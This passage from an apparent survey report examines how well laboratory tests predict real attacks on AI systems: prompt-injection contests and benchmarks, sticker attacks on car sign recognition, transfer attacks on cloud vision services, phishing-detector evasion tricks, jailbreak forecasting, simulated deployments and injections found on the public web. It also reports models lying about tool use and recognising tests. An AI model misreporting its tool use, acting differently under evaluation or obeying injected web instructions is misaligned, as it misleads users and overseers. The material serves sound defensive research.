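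The tasks were different, so subtracting one row from another doesn't show how much human ingenuity adds. The fixed tests covered prompt injection, including attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, whereas the human testers attacked the kinds of task that OpenAI had used in training. The fall from 36.2% to 11.7% may therefore be larger than it would be on unfamiliar tasks. However, the testers made more attempts against the trained model, an average of 52 per task instead of 33, and the success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

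Fixed tests can also underrate a defence. Guo and colleagues added a monitor, a second copy of the trained model that checks each answer. It did not seem effective in their fixed tests, but human attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% (about 31 successes) to 7.1% (about 19), though this could be partly chance. An automated attacker that OpenAI trained against the model also progressed much more slowly when the monitor was present.

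Gray Swan's public contests involve far more attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, at rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

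The rates depend on who took part and what they chose to attack. Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Participants could also see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers often don't. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates, because the organisers hid the models' names and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

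CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Attacks saved from GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks saved from Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. If this pattern holds generally, a fixed test set collected from older, weaker models will make a newer model look safer than it is.

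### Realism and repeatability

CAISI, Conley and Chang, and Dziemian and colleagues all favour adaptive tests because real attackers look for the weaknesses of a particular target. Ma and colleagues agree that tests should adapt, but object that attacks developed with human help are "neither reproducible nor scalable". Another team can't hire the same people with the same knowledge, and a developer can't run a contest after every small change to a model. A fixed test set is easy to rerun and can at least show whether a new version has become weaker against known attacks.

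Automated attackers are easier to reuse, but the result depends on which one the tester chooses. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, three models attacked the same three targets. Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its tests, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, but in three times as many tests. A model may also refuse to produce some attacks that a person would try.

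Feedback does not always make an attack stronger. Fang and colleagues compared attacks that learn from the target's replies with attacks that try many independent variations. The attacks that learn had a higher average success rate against GPT-4 (71.5% versus 45.0%) but a lower one against GPT-5.1 (26.8% versus 50.9%). These averages cover only six attacks that learn and five that don't, but they show that an adaptive test can miss weaknesses that a simpler one finds.

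A weak adaptive test can therefore give false reassurance. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection and describes an attempt to test it with an automated adaptive attacker. In most runs the attacker never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks. Research on image classifiers supports this caution. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study that broke 13 defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

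One compromise is to standardise the attacker instead of the attacks. Ma and colleagues do this, much as AutoAttack did for image classifiers. Their benchmark can also use new attacks as starting points, but each addition makes later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

Another approach is to repeat the human contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. These changes keep the test current but make it hard to compare one round with the next. Including some of the same models in consecutive rounds would make comparison easier.

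## From laboratory scores to attacks on real vision and security systems

Even in a public contest, the organisers set the terms. To find out whether laboratory scores carry over to products, some researchers have tried published attacks on cars, cloud services and security software. An attack has model-level success if it makes the model give a wrong output, and system-level success if it gets the result that the attacker wants from the whole product. Because these products contain more than a model, an attack can achieve one without the other.

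### Traffic signs

Many new cars read road signs with a camera and show them on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four recent car models by putting stickers on the signs. They used the three attacks that earlier researchers had shown to transfer between models in physical tests, and prepared each on two surrogate models. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one each, which gave five recognition functions to attack and 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate.

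The team drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The cars displayed every unaltered sign. The attack hid the altered sign on all three runs in two of the 30 combinations, and on none of the runs in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations in which it worked on the cars |
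|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best laboratory score was the only one that never worked in these tests, although its inventors had used it to fool a commercial car. Two successes are too few to show that the attacks' true ranking differs from the laboratory ranking, but they don't support the laboratory ranking either.

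Both successes were against the same car's recognition of stop signs. An attacker who could try all six versions of the attacks would therefore have beaten one function in five. The 6.67% average would badly mislead that car's owner. Three runs are also very few. By the Wilson formula, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, and three failures with one as high as 56%.

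The 51.6% and the 6.67% also measure different things. The original papers generally averaged the attack's success over video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

The low rate probably isn't due to errors in reproducing the attacks. None of the three original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the teams. In laboratory tests, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% for the originals.

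Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one car model from each of four brands.

### Hiding a sign and faking one

Wang and colleagues suggest that one major cause of the low success rate may be that cars keep signs in memory after they are out of sight. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

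If a car remembers each sign it detects, an attack that hides a sign has to work every time the car could detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once. Suppose, for simplicity, that the car has one chance to detect a sign in each of 20 frames, and that either attack works 90% of the time in each frame, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, but a fake sign is almost certain to register at least once. A test that averaged over frames would give both attacks a success rate of 90%.

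At normal speeds, a sign can be in view for as little as two to five seconds, and a car can memorise it within one second. The car may have only two to five chances to detect it, so the hiding attack would succeed 81% of the time with two chances and 59% with five. The car park test was much slower, since a car at 5 mph takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance from the starting point to the sign. Hiding attacks might therefore work more often on a real road than they did in the test.

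Wang and colleagues propose two revised metrics that allow for this memory. They divide the approach to the sign into n stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each stretch, f₁ to fₙ. If the car has m chances to memorise the sign, the scores are

hiding = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

faking = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

Here m is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, divided by the distance it travels in the time it needs to memorise it. The team calculated the hiding score for attacks on laboratory models, averaged over several speeds and memorising times:

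| Hiding attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, revised | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's white-box score falls so far because the attack worked in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, and a hiding attack can fail if it is weak over even one range of distances. The transfer results are averages over six other models, and RP2 did better on those models at that distance.

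The revised metrics can also change which attack looks more dangerous. SIB includes both a hiding attack and a faking attack. In the white-box test, hiding looked about three times as effective as faking when averaged over frames, but the revised scores were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking.

Both formulas assume that the car's chances are independent, which is unlikely because stickers that fool a camera at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19. If so, the formulas understate how often hiding attacks succeed and overstate how often faking attacks do.

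Memory also can't be the only reason the cars resisted, because the one car that didn't remember signs withstood every attack, and the one car the attacks fooled did remember them. The manufacturers don't publish how their systems work, so the other causes are unknown.

### Cloud image services

An attacker can send pictures directly to a cloud service, so the attack doesn't depend on stickers, cameras or weather. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) used this access to test whether laboratory findings about transfer attacks held for services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. For object recognition, they produced 36,000 altered pictures, 200 in each of 180 settings that varied the surrogate, its training and the attack. They also tested how well three of the services could tell men's faces from women's.

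Scoring the answers was difficult because each service returns several labels, which may not match those in the researchers' dataset. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service gave higher confidence scores to "sports" and "sphere" than to "baseball". Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class and counted an attack as successful if none of them appeared with enough confidence. The threshold was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for the other two, which tend to report lower confidence.

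The average success rate ranged from 6.4% to 23.2% across the services. These averages include many settings that a skilled attacker would not choose. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these results, which depend on the chosen classes, labels and thresholds. The ranking also changed when they counted how often a service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

They compared six laboratory findings with what happened on the services:

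| Laboratory finding | Result on the cloud services | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | One-step attacks did better here too | Yes |
| Attacks almost never transfer if they need a particular wrong label | They worked on 3% to 10% of pictures on average | In part |
| A larger L∞ budget helps attacks to transfer | The L2 size of the change mattered much more | In part |
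| Simpler surrogates work better | A surrogate of medium depth could beat both simpler and deeper ones | No |
| Surrogates from one family of networks, VGG, work best | No family was best overall | No |
| Attacks transfer better if the wrong label has a large lead in the surrogate's logits | A large lead often didn't help, and the lead in probability was a better guide | No |

The one finding that held was that FGSM transferred better than PGD, even though PGD is much stronger in white-box tests. This is a problem for anyone who uses white-box tests to predict attacks by outsiders. Mao and colleagues suggest that an attack is less likely to transfer if it uses too much information about the surrogate. The best attack for measuring a model's robust accuracy may therefore be a poor choice for attacking a product.

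FGSM may also do well because it changes the picture more. The correlation between the L2 size of a change and its success was above 0.8. Mao and colleagues also tried random changes, moving every pixel value up or down by 10% of its range and stopping when the surrogate got the picture wrong or after 1,000 tries. The services then failed on 16.5% to 39.1% of pictures, a higher rate than many purpose-built attacks achieved with the same L∞ budget. That 10% change is more than three times the usual 8/255, so some of these attacks may work mainly by degrading the picture.

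Newer attacks have had higher success rates. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks published between 2018 and 2023, including some that train a separate network to generate the changes to each image. With an L∞ budget of 16/255 and 100 images per attack, the success rate on Google Cloud Vision ranged from 55% for PGD to 94% for the best of these generators.

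In Mao and colleagues' results, PGD succeeded only about 24% of the time on Google's service. They counted an attack as successful only if every acceptable label disappeared, while Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the top label, so a change from "dog" to "mammal" would count. The two teams also used different surrogates and pictures, so the difference in their results doesn't show that the service had become weaker.

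Among the 25 versions of the attacks in Zhao and colleagues' table, those that did better on laboratory models also tended to do better on Google's commercial service. The rank correlation with success on Google's service, calculated from their table, is about 0.4 for DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, and about 0.6 for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. The four best attacks on Google's service all used generators, but one of them was among the six weakest on DenseNet-121.

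Sampling error probably lowers these correlations. With 100 pictures, a success rate of 65% has a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 74%, and 16 of the 25 results on Google's service were between 59% and 68%. The correlations also describe how attacks rank, while someone choosing between classifiers needs to know whether the ranking of models carries over. A test of one commercial service can't show that.

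### Files and pages that still work

A malware or phishing detector turns a file or web page into a list of features, such as which functions a program calls or how many links a page contains. Researchers can change that list directly and see whether the detector's answer changes, but a criminal has to produce a program that still runs or a page that still looks convincing. Although any set of pixel values makes a picture, some changes to a feature list don't correspond to any such program or page, so a score based on features can count attacks that nobody could carry out.

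Contests can avoid this problem by accepting only working attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2021 contest with ten phishing pages and seven detectors. Contestants could rewrite a page's code as long as the page looked the same in a browser, and they could see each detector's estimate of how likely each version was to be phishing. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

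The organisers ranked those four teams by the number of queries they had sent to the detectors. The winners used 320, the third-placed team 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982. The winning team was two people who finished on the last of the 42 days, while the third-placed team was one person who finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated most of its work. Query counts, which many papers use to measure the effort an attack takes, leave out this time and expertise. Elapsed time is also an imperfect measure, because the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals did.

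Apruzzese and colleagues report a similar result from a malware contest, in which experts easily fooled detectors designed with such attacks in mind. These contests show that working attacks are possible, but not how accurate a feature-based score would have been for the same detectors.

There is also evidence from pages that criminals put online. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran published detectors on real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. The detectors look for pages that imitate a known brand. All seven did worse than in their original papers. These are the shares of pages caught by the three best practical ones, first on 312,355 pages that imitated brands they had learned and then on all 451,514:

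| Detector | Brands it had learned | All brands |
|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% |
| Involution | 84.8% | 66.7% |
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% |

A fourth detector, PhishZoo, caught 86% of the pages but also flagged 94% of legitimate ones, which makes it useless in practice.

Some of Phishpedia's misses were due to an out-of-date list of known logos rather than evasion. Updating the list raised its detection rate from 74.5% to 88.0% on the brands it had learned. But when Ji and colleagues checked 6,000 failures by hand, they also found pages whose makers had removed the logo or the login form, or changed the logo's colour or lettering.

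These detection rates come closer to predictive validity than most, because the pages were real attempts at fraud. But they don't measure how often an attacker trying to beat these detectors would succeed, since the criminals were probably trying to evade commercial products. The pages also came from a database of reported phishing, so any that nobody recognised as phishing are missing.

### The methods that defenders see

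Apruzzese and colleagues also conducted the study that found 100 evasive pages among 4,600 uncertain cases from a commercial phishing detector. The most common tricks were restyling the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving the name out (16). Phishers have used similar methods for decades to confuse software that reads text in images.

This sample could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks. It included only pages that the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been in it. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't prove how the attackers made the pages, which would require asking the attackers.

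Public records contain little more evidence of real attacks. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" found two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six. In a presentation of the work, Apruzzese (2023) said the team had found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. Since attacks can go unnoticed, the lack of known incidents is weak evidence that none has happened.

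Other defences can also stop attackers before they reach the model that researchers usually test. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of protection against spam on Facebook:

1. The first looks for automated activity, which makes it hard to send thousands of test messages.
2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast.
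4. The fourth examines the content itself, and is where the classifiers that researchers study do most of their work.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Someone who could fool the content classifier on every attempt might still get very little spam through. Apruzzese and colleagues give no success rates for the layers, so we can't work out how much would get through.

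Facebook is unusually large, but limited access is common elsewhere. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box one. With that access, someone could attempt an attack, but it might well fail.

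Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries an outsider could send, and compared the answers with the number needed in 11 papers on black-box evasion:

| Queries | Respondents whose system allows this many | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
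| No limit | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% did not answer. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the systems, and most of those set no query limit. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through social media and online groups, and each described a single project. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the products most people use. An attacker may also get better access than the designers intended, for example by stealing an employee's password.

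### Exaggerated danger or an attacker yet to come

This evidence could mean that laboratory scores exaggerate the danger. The tests behind them give the attacker information, access and repeated attempts that few outsiders have, and they leave out the rest of the product. Most of the attacks on cars had no effect. Attackers also have to turn a successful method into a business. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues that the main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious pattern for defenders to recognise, and that computing an adversarial example is cheap by comparison.

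The other interpretation is that the scores measure vulnerability to attacks that criminals have not yet had a reason to use. A phisher who can get past a detector by blurring a logo doesn't need gradients. If the detector learns to recognise blurred logos, a more difficult method may become worth the effort. The phishing contest gave people a reason to try harder, and four teams beat every detector. The lack of known attacks on road signs is also weak evidence that cars are safe, because criminals have no obvious way to make money from hiding a stop sign.

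The two readings can both be true because they concern different questions. Tests on products help estimate how often attacks succeed, and for the cars they suggest that laboratory scores were much too high on average. They can't show how many people will try. How far each reading applies varies from product to product. The car whose stop-sign recognition failed on every run against two different attacks is vulnerable now, whether or not anyone ever has a reason to exploit it.

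Phishing detectors already face real attackers, and laboratory scores are more likely to measure the wrong attack methods than to exaggerate the danger. A detector could do well against small, optimised changes to pixels and still miss a phishing page with no logo. Research has mostly studied other problems. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% experimented on real systems.

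Better evidence for or against the second reading would require following attackers over time. If attackers turned to optimised attacks after a company blocked the simple tricks, the company's earlier laboratory scores would have been a useful warning. If they switched to another simple trick or an easier target, the scores would have had little to do with the threat the company faced. Apruzzese and colleagues examined one month of one detector's records, too short a period to show such a change.

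## From test scores to deployed language models

A company that runs a chatbot may have logs of millions of conversations, so it can compare its predictions from testing with what happened after release. Other researchers have tried the easier task of predicting the result of a large experiment from a small one.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

If every attempt on a goal has the same chance of success, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Across many goals, the average failure rate often falls more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that attackers soon achieve the easy goals, so the remaining failure rate depends on how many goals have a tiny chance of success per attempt.

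Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to make forecasts. They assume that the success rates for individual goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unreached after N attempts can then be predicted from the share after a smaller number, n:

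unreached after N = unreached after n × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small if many of the goals are very hard. If α is 0.3 and 40% of goals are unreached after 100 attempts, about 20% (0.4 × 0.1^0.3) would still be unreached after 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict the share of goals reached within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points (1.25 according to the paper's introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Extra attempts could also reverse a ranking in their tests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the request did worse at first than a more elaborate one but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

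The power law does not always hold. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* found that Llama 3 8B Instruct did not follow it, because the success rates on individual requests lacked the long tail of very small values that produces a power law. *Escaping Alignment* argues that the exponent always rises slowly with the number of attempts. If so, a forecast that fixes the exponent after a small test will underestimate a persistent attacker's success. The paper's five-parameter formula predicted results for 10,000 variations of a request from tests with at most 100. But the paper tested only small open models, and most of its experiments added random noise to a model's internal representation of the request, which an outsider can't do.

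The choice of curve can greatly change the estimate. In the Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded on 33.6% of targets within 10 attempts and 63.0% within 100. A power law through those two points gives about 79% within 1,000 attempts. If attacks always fail on the remaining 37% of targets, which also fits the data, the figure stays at 63%.

### Forecasting the worst query

Deployment also brings far more kinds of query than a test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst result among tens of thousands of queries from a sample of 100 to 1,000. Their method has four steps:

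1. For each query in the sample, find its elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most queries that seem to fail have a small chance of working.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the points will lie close to a straight line.
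4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

A straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million (10^−6) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size. The method would then predict exponents of about −2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000, and the latter is a chance of about one in 60. A developer could therefore predict harmful answers before observing any.

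Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the experiments, they calculated the probability that the target model would give one particular harmful answer, or a key word in it. They compared their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are typical factors, converted from the paper's average errors on a logarithmic scale:

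| What they forecast | Their method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 50 times too high or low | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20 times | 320 times |

For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful content. The forecasts in this experiment were right in 75% of cases about whether any query would work more than half the time.

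These forecasts were checked against larger samples of queries from the same source, at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and not against real deployments. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, which the method does not cover. For example, CAISI's new attacks on an AI agent worked far more often than the known ones, and no one could have forecast that from the known attacks.

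### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with what they did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. They had the new model write the next reply, and another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

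The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although it had updated the method after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, the correlation between the predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is whether the simulation does better than simple alternatives. One alternative assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Another uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which covers only nine of the 20 categories. These are the numbers of categories in which the simulation's forecast for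 GPT-5.4 was closer:

| Compared with | Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Rate changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Challenging Prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Overall, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). Its advantage over Challenging Prompts was just significant (p = 0.047).

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than Challenging Prompts did. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in the categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts was right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Vulnerability benchmarks also consist of prompts chosen because they cause trouble, so they may measure how a model handles hard cases but be poor predictors of whether ordinary users will see more or fewer failures.

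The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation's software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

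Simulation may also avoid the problem that models can recognise artificial tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could get a misleading score.

### Testing with public conversations

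Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. On average, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

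Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. When they ranked the models separately for each kind of misbehaviour, the average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was 0.57. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it is least useful for agents that use tools, which are the systems most exposed to prompt injection.

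These forecasts mainly concern ordinary use. Some of the people in the logs may have been trying to jailbreak ChatGPT, but the study measured misbehaviour across all sampled traffic, not how often attacks succeeded. It also left out business customers, programmers using the models through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. An attacker would respond to the new model's replies, but the simulation generates only one new reply to an old conversation. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

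### Jailbreaking the whole product

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks against models with filters on both inputs and outputs. Nearly every jailbreak technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter, so they argue that tests of the model alone may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

Any one product might still not have stopped all the attacks, since a company may not use the filter that works. Xin and colleagues also found that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests.

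Another way to test a whole product is to measure how long an expert needs to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures the time taken to find a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. The institute found one for every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

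The time needed also depends on what the attacker wants. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives an example in which a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. According to The Decoder, the institute later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

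Expert time is easier to relate to a real attacker's decision than a success rate is, and it still distinguishes between products that all eventually fail. But timing a single search gives only a rough measurement. If searches on a product took seven hours on average and were equally likely to succeed at any moment, one in 40 would finish within 11 minutes and one in 40 would take more than 26 hours. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the institute's result, because the 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak.

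The time needed for the first success is also a poor guide to the time needed for later ones. If someone spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and then uses it for 1,000 requests, the search averages 25 seconds per request. Anyone who finds the jailbreak online can use it with almost no effort until the company blocks it. The institute expects a novice working alone to need far longer than its experts did to find one.

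The difficulty of an attack can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but this gives only a lower limit on the cost of attacking them, because a tester with more money or a better method might have succeeded.

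### Contests and bounties

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break specific rules. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke every kind of rule at least once. When the organisers reused a selection of the attacks, one attempt per rule was enough to break 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten attempts per rule were enough to break nearly all of them on most models.

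If benchmarks predict how models fare against people, they should put the models in a similar order to the contests. The evidence on this is thin. After the 2026 contest, in which attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks as a fixed benchmark and ran them on all the models. The order was broadly the same, with the Claude models again the most robust. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had easily the worst result in the contest, did better on the benchmark than two other models:

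| Model | Share of saved attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

The benchmark rates are much higher than the contest rates because every saved attack had already worked on at least one model.

The separate Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 also ranks the three Claude models that appear in both in the same order as the contest. Opus 4.5 was the hardest to attack, then Sonnet 4.5, then Haiku 4.5. Three models would be in the same order by chance one time in six. Gray Swan built that benchmark from contest attacks too, so neither comparison shows that an independently developed benchmark would predict a contest's results.

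General ability is a poor substitute for such a benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues compared the contest results with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 between a model's score and the attack success rate. With 13 models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance. The UK AI Security Institute made a similar comparison using attacks from an agent security contest and found that GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

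Companies also pay people who report weaknesses in their products, as Google does through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program. A successful report proves that a weakness exists, but to calculate a success rate, the company would also have to know how many people tried and failed.

### Injections on the public web

To find out what attacks people attempt outside organised contests, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for instructions aimed at AI systems. It first searched for typical phrases, which also matched many articles about prompt injection. It then used its Gemini model to classify each match as a real injection or not, and people checked the results.

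The real injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and instructions telling AI systems to stay away. Google found a few that tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude and looked like experiments or jokes. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not say how many there were.

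Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give more detail. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. They also worked out who had probably put them there:

| Source | Share of injections |
|---|---|
| The site's operator | 80.6% |
| Others who publish on the site, such as employers posting jobs | 17.6% |
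| Users, for example in comments | 1.8% |

With two further sources included, the total was about 15,400 injections. Around 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect bots, and 1,500 to influence what AI systems said about someone or something. Most of the people who wrote the injections were not trying to steal from anyone. The most common type was an instruction to the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

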